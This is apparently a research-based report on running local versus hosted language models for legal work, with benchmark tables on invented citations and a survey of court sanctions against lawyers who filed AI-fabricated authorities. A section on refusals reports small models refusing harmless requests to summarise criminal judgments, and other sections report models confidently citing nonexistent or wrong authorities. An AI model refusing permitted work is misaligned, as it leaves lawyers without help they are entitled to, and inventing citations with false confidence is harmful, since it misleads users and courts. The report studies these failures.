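| Qwen3.8 27B | Open | 3.18 | 5.48 | 6.04 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Open | 3.35 | 4.93 | 5.83 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Closed | 3.49 | 4.62 | 5.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | Open | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.57 |

With the search tool, Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 7.78. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 6.39 and beat six of the 13 proprietary models. The gap is much wider when models answer from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher without the search tool than every open-weight model did with it.

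The models that a firm could run on a modest server are lower in the table. Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran 13 of the open-weight models on their own machine, which had four 80-gigabyte cards. Muse Glimmer 30B scored highest of these, at 4.93, slightly better than the hosted model Claude Haiku 5.5, and needed only two of the cards. But all five models with 8 billion parameters, the size that suits a desktop card, scored below 1.6 with search.

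The grading may favour the hosted models somewhat. The three AI graders came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose models took the top seven places, and AI graders tend to prefer answers from their own family of models. This bias could explain some of the lead, but it could hardly explain a gap of several points between the best models and the 8-billion-parameter ones.

### Invented statutes and the search tool

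Software, not an AI grader, counted the invented citations by checking each cited section against a database of Thai statutes. It flagged a citation if the law did not exist or had no such section, and left out any citation it could not confirm or rule out using the database.

| Model | Invented, from memory | Invented, with search | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 5.3 |
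| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.2% | 0.0% | 9.2 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | 11.1% | 0.0% | 16.1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash (open) | 14.9% | 1.1% | 10.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (open) | 37.6% | 0.7% | 5.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (open) | 44.3% | 0.5% | 2.9 |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B (open) | 23.8% | 23.8% | 0 |

When citing laws from memory, the best hosted models almost never invented a section. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9% of the sections it cited, and a version that its developer, Z.ai, trained further for legal work still invented 11.1%. Across all 33 models, about four in five invented citations named a law that does not exist, and the rest cited a nonexistent section of a real law.

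With the search tool, the rate of invented identifiers fell to zero or nearly zero for all 13 proprietary models and both DeepSeek models. For most other open-weight models that searched, it was also about 1% or less. A model that searches copies the identifier from the text it has found, so it has little opportunity to invent one.

Qwen3-8B invented 19.2% of its citations even when it had a search tool, because it never used the tool. Three other models, including OpenThaiGPT 8B, never used it either, and Typhoon-S 8B searched on only one question in three. Pathumma 8B searched nearly three times per question but scored lower with the tool than without it. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that it could not make use of the text it found.

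Extra legal training can make this problem worse. OpenThai 2.0 Legal is based on a Nemotron model that searched about three times per question. After training on Thai legal text, it stopped searching, and its score with the search tool available fell from 1.45 to 0.87. By contrast, after Z.ai's legal training, FlashX Legal searched more often than the original model and scored 0.63 points higher with the tool, although its recall of the law was slightly worse. A firm considering an open model sold as "legal" should check whether it still searches.

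A firm can also set its software to search before every answer instead of letting the model decide whether to search. That should prevent many invented citations, but it cannot correct poor reasoning. Qwen3-8B scored only 2.57 even when it was given exactly the sections the court used.

### Real citations in wrong answers

A model that rarely invents citations can still be unreliable. With search, Nemotron 3 Nano's rate of invented citations fell from 44.3% to 0.5%, but most of its answers were still poor, and it scored only 1.62 out of 10. A lawyer who checked only that each cited section existed would have found almost nothing wrong.

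Supplying the right sections isolates this weakness, because the model doesn't have to find them. The proprietary models reached the court's outcome in 72% to 92% of their answers, and the open-weight models in 39% to 79%. Within a single model, citation quality explained only 13% of the variation in scores with search.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored the same with its own searches as with the court's sections, so a better search tool would probably not help it much. Every other open-weight model lost between 0.48 and 1.61 points when it had to find the law itself. Better search would help those models, but none of them would catch up with the leading hosted models.

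Alkiek and colleagues point out that a user with only local models has no larger model to pass a hard question to. The user can let the model reason for longer, take the majority answer from several attempts, or give the question to a person. Giving it to a person is the safest option for an unsettled point of law.

### The age of the law in a firm's library

In 2015 Thailand amended the statute that governed the sister's case. The current text gives the money to full siblings when none of the listed heirs exists. A model given that text interprets it sensibly but concludes that the sister should have been paid in 2014, when the earlier version still applied.

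Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured the effect of this mistake by giving 13 open-weight models the correct sections for a larger set of 1,670 questions, once as the text stood on the date of the decision and once as it stands today. The current text lowered scores by 0.25 points where the legislature had amended a section and by 0.79 where the old section was no longer in force.

The average drop of 0.25 combines two groups of questions. Scores fell by 0.45 on the 428 questions where the amendment had changed the relevant rule, but did not fall on the other 331, where it had changed only the wording. The stronger models lost more because they relied more on the text they were given. Muse Glimmer 30B lost 1.35 points on repealed law.

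The models usually cited the right section number whichever version of the text they read, so a reviewer has to check the date of the text as well as the section number to catch the error.

A firm that builds its own library for a local model should therefore keep superseded and repealed provisions, with the dates on which they applied. The search software should select the version in force on the date that matters in the dispute. When the models searched a collection organized this way instead of the current statutes, they scored 0.47 points higher on repealed law and 0.11 higher on amended law. The gains were small partly because even this search found the court's sections only 48% of the time.

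A library can also go out of date if nobody updates it, and the model will then apply an old rule to a new dispute. NitiBench+ did not test for this error, but its predecessor gives a sense of how quickly statutes change. That earlier test used Thai statutes as they stood in 2024, and two years later 2.3% of its citations were out of date, including one on the minimum age for marriage. A commercial research service updates its database for all its customers, but a firm with its own library has to assign somebody to do it.

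### American case citations from memory

Hosted models had a much smaller advantage in a test of American case law. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) used 1,000 American court opinions to test 21 models without a search tool. In one task, the model received a lawyer's question based on an opinion and had to list the cases the court cited. In another, it received some of those citations and had to supply the rest. The score, out of 100, rewards finding the court's citations and penalises adding others.

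Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on both tasks, with 6.80 on the first and 6.35 on the second. DeepSeek V3.1, whose weights are public, scored 5.31 on the first task. Llama 3.1 scored 3.82 with 70 billion parameters and 1.47 with 8 billion. SaulLM-54B, an open-weight model trained on legal text, scored 3.77. On the second task, the open-weight Qwen3-14B scored 6.34, almost the same as Claude.

These scores somewhat understate the models' accuracy, because a real and relevant case counts as wrong if the original court did not cite it. The models' confidence is more worrying. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of the low-scoring answers named a specific authority instead of expressing uncertainty. For GPT-5-mini, the figure was 89%. Some of these authorities were real, but a lawyer would have had to look them up to know which.

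Chen and colleagues then told three open-weight models not to guess if they were unsure of a citation. The share of Llama 3.1 8B's low-scoring answers that named an authority fell from 100% to 62.7%, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 89.8% to 69.9%. Mistral 7B's share hardly changed. None of the three gave noticeably more correct citations. The instruction is easy to add and may be worth including, but it can't give a model knowledge it lacks.

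The best hosted models probably did so much better on Thai statutes than on American cases for two reasons. The Thai test used current models, while the American test used models from 2025 or earlier. Statutes are also easier to memorise. All the questions in NitiBench+ rely on about 3,000 sections, and the most important of these appear in many decisions, unlike an obscure American case. The near-zero Thai rates therefore may not apply to American case citations.

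When models can search, hosted ones clearly outperform local ones on American law too. In Legal Research Bench, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 passed just over a third as many questions as Claude Opus 4.8.

### Two studies of academic references

Two studies from March 2026 seem to disagree on whether open-weight models invent more citations. Both asked models for academic references from memory, then searched for each one in databases of published research.

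Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models and found almost no difference between the open-weight models, which invented 41.3% of their references, and the closed ones, which invented 42.3%. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, tested four models and found a large difference. They could confirm 38.1% of the references from Claude Sonnet and 23.5% from GPT-4o, both closed models, but only 9.0% from Qwen 2.5 14B and 6.8% from Llama 3.1 8B, both open-weight.

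The choice of models probably explains most of the conflict. Naser's open-weight group included very large models such as DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2.5, while the closed group consisted of the cheaper "mini", "nano" and "Haiku" models. Zhao and colleagues compared two small open-weight models with two leading hosted ones, which are presumably much larger. They acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effects of size and openness.

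Naser's results suggest that larger models invent fewer references. The larger of two Llama 4 models invented 33.5% of its references and the smaller 49.4%. GPT-5-mini invented 11.4% and the smaller GPT-5-nano 23.3%. Newer models did not always invent fewer, since Claude Haiku 4.5 invented more than Haiku 3.5.

Pooling the references also hides a difference between the closed and open models. The two GPT-5 models were the most accurate closed models, but they carry less weight in the 42.3% figure because they wrote less than half as many references as the others. If each model counts equally, the closed group's rate falls to 37.1%, while the open group's stays at about 41.5%.

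The two studies also treat doubtful references differently. More than half of the references Naser counted as invented were probably real papers with some details wrong. Zhao and colleagues put doubtful references in a separate category, which held about half of the total. The percentages are therefore not comparable between the studies, but the ranking within each study is still informative.

A firm choosing a model to run on a laptop should expect it to be clearly less reliable than a hosted one, as in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. Naser's comparison is more relevant to a firm that can afford to run a model the size of DeepSeek's. Either firm should be wary of asking a model to cite recent authority from memory. When Zhao and colleagues restricted the references to recent years, the share they could confirm fell to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and 1.1% for Llama 3.1 8B.

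### One legal assistant, hosted and local

A firm that replaces a hosted system with a local one usually changes both the model that searches and the model that writes. *Cloud and On-Premises Deployment of Uzbek Legal RAG via Targeted Retriever Fine-Tuning* shows how much each change reduces answer quality. The developers asked 504 questions about Uzbek law and had another AI model grade the answers for completeness, accuracy, unsupported statements and legal understanding. The software automatically searched before every answer.

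| Search model | Writing model | Overall score, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's hosted model | Gemini 3 Flash (hosted) | 0.850 |
| Google's hosted model | Gemma 4 31B (open) | 0.803 |
| Google's hosted model | Qwen3.6 35B (open) | 0.721 |
| UTE-1 (open) | Gemma 4 31B (open) | 0.724 |
| UTE-1 (open) | Qwen3.6 35B (open) | 0.671 |

The hosted product (first row) and the version for clients whose data cannot leave their premises (last row) differ by 0.179. Replacing the writing model accounts for 0.129 of that, and replacing the search model for the other 0.050. With Gemma as the writer, the weaker search accounts for more of the drop (0.079) than the change of writer does (0.047). A firm therefore has to test its own combination to find out which part to improve.

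Gemma also scored higher than the Qwen model that the developers chose for the local version. They chose Qwen because it was faster, typically finishing an answer in 30 seconds, while Gemma took 64 on the same hardware. Part of the loss in the local version therefore comes from choosing the faster model.

With the open search model, the local Gemma system made fewer unsupported statements than the hosted product, but its answers were less complete. It scored 0.879 against 0.772 for avoiding unsupported statements, and 0.534 against 0.831 for completeness. A lawyer who reads the sources anyway might prefer this trade-off, although omitting an exception can still lose a case.

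Poor search can be mistaken for a poor model. *AquiLLM* (2026), which tested a system with open-weight models on scientific documents, traced several failures to the search and the software around it. A firm that gets bad answers from a local system should check which passages the model received before buying a bigger one.

No public test appears to compare a local system with retrieval against Westlaw or Lexis. The error rates that Magesh and colleagues found for those companies' 2024 tools cannot substitute for such a test, because both the products and the questions were different. A fair test would put the same questions about American law to both kinds of system and have lawyers grade the answers without knowing which system produced them. It would also have to account for differences in the legal databases, since Westlaw and Lexis would benefit from their own even if the local model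 were equally good.

### Compression

Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran their 13 local models uncompressed. A firm that has to compress a model to fit its hardware may get worse results, but there is little evidence on how much worse they would be on legal tasks.

The clearest warning comes from *Secure or Suspect?* (2025), which counted how often models named software packages that do not exist. Compressing models to 8 bits per parameter raised the rate moderately, and compressing them to 4 bits raised it sharply, most of all in small models. On one test, the rate for a model with half a billion parameters rose from 54% to 99%. Models have to remember case citations exactly, as they do package names, so compression might also lead them to invent more citations. But law firms use much larger models than the one in that test.

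*DecompressionLM* (2026), which measures the concepts a model can produce from memory, reports a similar result. A 4-bit version consistently produced the fewest core concepts. General legal ability also mattered. Of 21 models, the five that ranked highest on a law exam invented 15.3% of the legal concepts they produced, compared with 34.9% for the five that ranked lowest.

### Work on a document that the lawyer supplies

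Local models are most competitive with hosted ones when the document contains all the information the task requires. The lawyer can also check the result against that document without searching for outside authority.

*Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (Vaddi, 2026) compared seven open-weight models with two inexpensive hosted ones. In one task, the models had to decide whether a contract clause supported, contradicted or did not address a statement such as "the recipient may keep copies after the agreement ends". The open-weight Qwen3-A3B was right 77.5% of the time, and OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o-mini was right 76.6% of the time.

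The result was less favourable on CaseHOLD, a test in which the model reads part of an opinion and picks the correct holding of a cited case from five choices. Qwen3-A3B averaged 55.8% and GPT-4o-mini 62.2%, though Qwen did better when the prompt included three worked examples. One of the choices is always right, so the test does not show whether a model would answer that none of them fits, which *Commit or Abstain?* examines.

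Qwen3-A3B is also larger than it seems. It uses about 3 billion parameters at a time but has 30 billion in total, which take up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits, too much for a desktop graphics card. Vaddi ran the models through cloud services, where this did not matter. Among models that fit on a desktop card uncompressed, Qwen2.5-7B answered 68.3% of the contract questions correctly, Llama 3.1 8B 57.8%, and Nemotron-9B 30.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

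*MÖVE* (2026), a test for the German public sector, measured how faithfully models answered from a text they were given. Models with more than 70 billion parameters averaged 0.81 out of 1, those with 20 to 70 billion averaged 0.76, and smaller ones averaged 0.61. The small models ranged from 0.20 to 0.81, so the best of them matched the average large model. Across all sizes, models averaged 0.54 on a set of legal questions and 0.76 on the two other sets. The lower legal score may reflect the length of the legal texts, about 5,500 words, as well as possible errors in some of the reference answers, which came from the web.

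Size does not guarantee a faithful summary either. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) tested summaries of Arabic text. ALLaM's summaries were unfaithful to the original in 1% of cases, compared with 15.67% for the 70-billion-parameter model Jais. The study attributes the difference to the models' design and training.

Small models can also prepare documents for other software. *A Reproducibility Study of Graph-Based Legal Case Retrieval* (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B in place of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to process court cases for a search system, and the search results improved on every measure. GPT-3.5-Turbo was already old by then, so this shows only that the small model was good enough for the job.

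None of these studies tests translation, although it is one of the main uses of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's system. A firm can run its own test on documents it already has professional translations for.

### Refusals

A local model can also fail by refusing to do the work. Criminal files describe violence and sexual abuse, and developers train models to refuse some requests on those subjects. A model may then refuse a lawyer who only wants a summary of the facts.

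Kucherenko and colleagues gave their four small models 1,000 harmless requests on sensitive subjects, with and without a sentence in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel at a national supreme court. The models refused between 2 and 20 times as often when the sentence was included, even though guides to using AI often recommend stating one's role. The increase was statistically significant for Llama, Gemma and Apertus, but not for Qwen, which rarely refused anything.

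They then asked the models to extract the key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real criminal judgments from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. These are the shares that the models refused without and with the sentence about working for a supreme court:

| Model | German | French | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6% → 28.5% | 12.5% → 23.4% | 18.8% → 69.0% |
| Apertus 8B | 0.8% → 2.5% | 1.1% → 19.3% | 1.4% → 3.9% |
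| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.1% → 0.1% | 0.4% → 0.1% | 0.5% → 0.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.2% → 0.2% |

Llama's refusal rate ranged from 19.0% to 40.3% across the three languages. This matters in a country like Switzerland, where two clerks at the same court who work in different languages could get very different help from the same model. Gemma refused almost none of the real paragraphs, although it had refused more of the test requests when the user claimed a legal role.

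The study tested no hosted models, so it does not show whether local models refuse more often than hosted ones. It shows that two models of the same size can differ greatly in how often they refuse on the same files. Llama 3.1 8B would be a poor choice for a criminal defence practice. Qwen 3 8B would rarely refuse, although a model of the same name did very badly on Thai law.

A refusal is easier to notice than an invented citation, at least when a person reads each answer. If software summarises 500 witness statements overnight, a few refusals could go unnoticed and leave gaps in the file. The simplest remedy is to leave out the sentence about being a lawyer. A firm can also run a few hundred paragraphs from its old criminal cases through each model it is considering and count the refusals.

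## What have courts done to lawyers who filed fabricated citations?

American courts have usually responded to fabricated citations with a warning or a fine of a few thousand dollars. In the worst cases they have suspended lawyers, ordered them to pay the other side's fees, or ended the client's case. No judge in the decisions discussed here reduced a sanction because of the tool the lawyer used.

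### From one case to more than 2,300

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in Manhattan decided in June 2023. A passenger was suing the airline over a knee injury from a serving cart. His lawyer asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and cited several nonexistent ones in a brief. Avianca's lawyers could not find them, and when the judge demanded copies, the passenger's lawyers filed opinions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes him as finding bad faith in "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court". He was punishing the lawyers both for the original mistake and for what they did after they had reason to doubt the cases.

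Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the main list of cases involving fabricated citations. He generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the list held 2,203 matters worldwide on 19 October 2026, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203, someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support. By 23 November the total had reached 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

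The number of cases may be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He mostly credits better AI models and tools, and he told Robert that he does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

The fall is probably smaller than it looks. In October the list had 1,264 decisions from the whole year, but five weeks later it had 1,273 from the first nine months alone, so Charlotin was still adding older decisions. Courts also rule months after a brief is filed, so the autumn figures partly reflect briefs from the spring.

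Vaquill counted the list's American entries on 12 October and found 587 involving lawyers and 885 involving people who represented themselves. The lawyers' cases rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 158 of the 587 record a payment of more than a dollar, and the median payment is $3,000. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116. Many of the other entries are warnings or orders to explain, so the list is not a count of sanctions.

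### What raised the penalty

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 for filing briefs with fabricated citations. He had used ChatGPT to improve the writing in his appeal briefs and said he had not known that it could invent sources. The court discovered the fabrications itself. In *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*, Rovini (2026) counts 21 fabricated citations and quotations in the case.

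The largest monetary sanction on record against American lawyers for fabricated citations came in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. Over five months, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed three briefs containing 15 nonexistent cases and eight false quotations. The tool that produced the citations has not been identified, and one of the clients may have been the person who used it. The defendants pointed out the errors repeatedly. According to the Washington State Bar Association's *Parade of Horribles*, the lawyers gave no explanation and offered only to file a list of corrections if the defendants asked for sanctions. They had also deleted some of the false cases but kept the statements of law they had cited them for, which the judge called a coverup.

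In December 2025 the judge struck the briefs and dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good. The fine followed a formula from an Oregon appeals court, $500 for each false case and $1,000 for each false quotation. An order on fees followed in March 2026. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* gives the division of those fees between the lead lawyer and the local lawyer who had vouched for the filings in Oregon, and it agrees with the total in Charlotin's data:

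| What the court ordered | Who must pay | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Lead lawyer | $15,500 |
| 85% of the defendants' fees | Lead lawyer | About $80,500 |
| 15% of the defendants' fees | Local counsel | About $14,200 |
| Total | | $110,204 |

The plaintiffs lost their claims partly because of evidence that one of them had taken part. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in Manhattan, Affable lost without any such finding. Its lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief in June 2025 in which 14 of about 60 cited cases did not exist. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, noticed within two days and sent Feldman a list. Feldman asked MacMull to check a new draft, then falsely told MacMull that he had already informed the court.

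In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. He replied with a letter about the scribes of ancient Assyria. The letter contained a false quotation from *Mata*, and his next brief cited another case that did not exist.

Under oath, Feldman said he had found cases through Google and vLex, a research service with some AI features, and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review, including a citation checker called Paxton AI. He thought the checking software might have introduced the errors. He said he had not opened the cases because he had no time to go to the law library, where he could use Westlaw and Lexis. Failla believed only that AI had invented the citations. She said that even if the rest of his account were true, he would still have broken the rules by citing cases he had not read.

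On 5 February 2026 the judge entered judgment against Affable, a sanction courts reserve for extreme cases. She considered five factors, and all of them counted against Affable's lawyer, Feldman: bad faith, harm to others, whether there was a pattern, whether he had corrected the errors, and whether he was likely to repeat them. Affable bore the consequences because the law generally holds parties to what their lawyers do. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October the judge ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

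In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (March 2026), two lawyers filed appeal briefs that cited fake cases and misstated the trial record. The federal appeals court for Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan fined each of them $15,000. It also ordered them to pay more than $30,000 towards the other side's fees, plus double costs, and sent its order to the chief judge for possible discipline. The judges stressed the work they had to do to check every citation.

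Making up testimony can be as serious as making up case law. In September 2026, the New Mexico Supreme Court fined a lawyer in a murder appeal over police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, November 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a recent Delaware case in which the plaintiffs' lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He was leading a test of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, and used it to help draft and shorten a brief. A junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations, but he filed the brief without checking the authorities himself. The brief cited real cases but attributed some made-up quotations and legal propositions to them.

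The defendants told the court about the errors in the brief in January 2026. The next day the lawyer filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. He also complained that the defendants should have spoken to him before going to the judge. The judge later answered that there was "nothing to negotiate" and ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. He eventually accepted full responsibility, and his clients won the dispute.

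Rovini lists the factors that usually make a sanction harsher or lighter, which are the number of fabrications, any false quotations, whether the lawyer kept filing fabrications after a warning, how quickly the lawyer admitted and corrected the error, remorse, and the effect on the case. Once the brief is filed, the lawyer's response is the easiest factor to control. In *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, an Oregon law firm that had filed two fabricated citations promptly acknowledged them and took its own steps to correct the error. This satisfied the same federal court that dismissed *Couvrette*.

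Two federal appeals courts have said that lawyers might have received lighter sanctions if they had been more candid. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), the judges fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the judges fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from that court for six months, noting that an early disclosure and apology might have reduced the penalty.

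Telling a court that most of the citations were accurate can make a bad impression. In *LeTennier*, a New York foreclosure appeal from January 2026, the lawyer cited at least 23 fabricated cases across five documents, more than half of them after the other side had complained. He told the judges that 90% of his citations were accurate. They fined him $5,000 for the fabrications, and him and his client $2,500 each for a frivolous appeal.

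Judges still disagree about how severely to punish these lawyers. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026) describes *McCarthy v. DEA*, in which the majority gave the lawyer only a reprimand, since their court had never warned the profession about unchecked AI research. The dissenting judge thought nobody needed that warning. The majority of Alabama's Supreme Court dismissed an appeal because of extensive fabrications, but other justices found the punishment too harsh.

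### Errors from paid legal tools

Lawyers who used products made for the profession have also been sanctioned or criticised. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer prepared appeal briefs with Westlaw's CoCounsel and left his staff to supervise the result. The briefs cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The judges held that citing real cases did not excuse him. In a passage quoted by LLRX, they wrote that a lawyer's duties of competence and candour "apply no matter the tools attorneys use". They also warned that the risk remains with tools from trusted legal companies.

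A similar problem arose six months later in *Mercante v. Tarzia*, which PacerMonitor (2025) lists as a suit for assault, libel or slander before Judge Margo Brodie in Brooklyn. On 2 October 2026 the court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

Checking only whether the cited cases exist would have revealed nothing wrong in *Farris*. Lawyers have also blamed paid tools for outright fabrications. In *Gonzalez v. Texas Taxpayers and Research Association* (January 2025), a lawyer whose brief contained invented cases said he had used "Lexis Nexis's AI citation generator", according to the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *The Growing Misuse of Gen AI in Federal Court*. These accounts may be unreliable, since a lawyer facing sanctions has a reason to name a respectable product. In *Fletcher*, the lawyer named Casetext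 and vLex among her sources, and the judges never established which source had produced the errors.

In January 2026, a New York trial judge addressed ignorance of AI as an excuse in *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect, P.C* (Kevins, 2026). She held a hearing on her own initiative after a junior lawyer filed a brief that AI had largely written. The supervising lawyer said he did not know how to use AI and believed the firm had recently obtained a version of Westlaw that included it. The judge treated this as a sign of incompetence. The study of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues was already out, and she thought he should have known that someone had to check the output. She fined both lawyers $1,000.

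Judges were therefore no more lenient with these lawyers for having used paid tools. This is consistent with the reasons judges give, which concern what the lawyer read, admitted and corrected. A lawyer who chose a better tool and checked its work would probably not have come before the judge.

### Local models in the record

None of the decisions discussed here attributes the errors to a model running on the lawyer's or firm's own hardware. The closest is a February 2025 Wyoming case against Walmart, in which the judge sanctioned three lawyers from Morgan & Morgan, a large American injury firm, over a filing that cited eight fabricated cases. The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* attributes the fabricated cases to MX2.law, the firm's in-house AI tool. But an in-house tool may still use a model hosted by an outside provider, so it is unclear where this one ran.

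The absence of local models from the record is weak evidence that they are safe. Vaquill found that 321 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers only imply that the lawyer used AI, and another 145 do not identify the tool. Some of those tools could have been local. Of the 117 entries that name a tool, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. Far fewer lawyers probably use local models than use ChatGPT, which alone could explain why none appear.

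A local model would be unlikely to change how a judge treats a false citation, but it might help the firm explain one. Feldman could not coherently explain how his errors arose, whereas a firm that keeps logs on its own server could show which prompt produced the citation and who, if anyone, checked it.

The US Justice Department's misconduct office published findings on two government lawyers' use of AI on the same day. One lawyer filed a document with fabricated quotations from an AI platform, then told the court he had filed a draft by mistake. The other uploaded confidential documents to a public AI platform, including two under a protective order and records with employees' medical information. A local model would have kept the second lawyer's documents away from the provider, but the first lawyer could still have filed fabricated quotations if he had used one.

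### Supervisors, firms and local counsel

Judges increasingly penalize law firms as well as the person who typed the prompt. In a case against the Chicago Housing Authority, its lawyers filed a post-trial motion that misrepresented the law in 14 places. An Illinois judge ordered one lawyer to pay $10,000 and the law firm $49,500 towards the other side's fees. In *Cassata*, the firm had to pay $8,000, far more than either lawyer. *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a New York appeals court fined a lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500 in June 2026.

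Restricting lawyers to approved AI tools may not be enough to protect a firm. In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District* (December 2025), a Mississippi firm responded to a first set of false citations by limiting AI use to the features in its case management software. A newly qualified lawyer ignored the rule and kept using Grok, xAI's chatbot. She drafted at least ten filings with fabrications and told the judge, "I was lazy." The judge removed her and two supervising lawyers from the case and ordered them to send the sanctions order to the judge in each of their other pending cases. The firm also had to audit its work and report the results.

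In *Leiske*, by contrast, the firm avoided a sanction. Its policy required an experienced lawyer to review all AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed training before the firm filed the brief. The judge treated these precautions as exceptional circumstances. The outcome may have differed from *Billups* because of timing and how far the problem had spread. In Delaware, one brief got past an existing policy, while the Mississippi firm wrote its rule after the first failure and then did not enforce it.

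Courts have also penalized local counsel. American lawyers who appear in a court where they are not admitted usually need a local colleague to join them, and that colleague may sign a brief someone else wrote. In *Couvrette*, the local lawyer had to pay 15% of the fees for not participating meaningfully in the case. In November 2026, a Delaware federal judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules, but fined only two of them $3,000. The third, who was local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports.

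### Lawyers who did not notice the other side's errors

Some judges now expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations as well as their own. In *Noland*, the appeal was frivolous, which would normally have helped the winning side recover its fees. The court refused to award them because the winning lawyers had not reported the false citations and apparently learned of them only from the court. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a Minnesota judge who found a similar failure "troubling" in *Nuvola v. Wright* but did not sanction the lawyer. The *Billups* judge also thought opposing counsel should have pointed out the false citations.

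The harshest result came in a California dispute between former partners over their dog. Leslie Munoz's lawyer cited two nonexistent cases in a letter. Joan Torres Campos's lawyer replied without noticing that they were fake, then drafted a proposed order citing them, and the trial judge adopted it. On appeal, Torres Campos argued that the judge had relied on fake law. The appeals court agreed, but held that Torres Campos had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had put the cases in the order.

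Thomas Wilkinson, who sits on the ABA's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate is "somewhat of a slippery slope". The client, who did nothing wrong, also pays for every hour spent looking up an opponent's cases. The client can recover that money only if the lawyer finds and reports errors, as MacMull's team did in *Flycatcher*. Still, a lawyer has to read the other side's main cases to answer them properly, and would then discover any that do not exist.

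### When judges rely on invented law

In the dog case, false citations reached a judge's order through the lawyers, but judges and their staff have also introduced errors themselves. In July 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained serious mistakes. They later told the US Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Both judges replaced their orders and tightened their procedures.

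Colombia's Supreme Court quashed a judge's order in November 2025 because of two false quotations from case law. Charlotin lists AI as the implied source. A judge's errors of this kind can do more harm than a lawyer's, since an order binds the parties and later lawyers may cite it. Judges also have no opponent to check their work before it takes effect, although the losing party has a strong reason to check it afterwards.

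### England

The leading English decision is *Ayinde*, in which the High Court considered two cases together in June 2025. In one, a barrister representing a homeless man in a housing claim against the London borough of Haringey cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI to write the claim, but the judges did not accept her account of her research. They concluded that she had either deliberately included false cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it.

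The other case was a claim for about £89 million against Qatar National Bank. Of the 45 authorities in the claimant's documents, 18 did not exist. The claimant, rather than his solicitor, had done the research, using AI, and the solicitor had relied on it without checking.

The judges referred the barrister and the solicitor to their regulators. They held that the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings, which can lead to prison. They decided not to start them, partly because she was very junior and questions remained about her supervision. They warned that they might not be as lenient next time and that the worst cases could go to the police. An earlier judge had already ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

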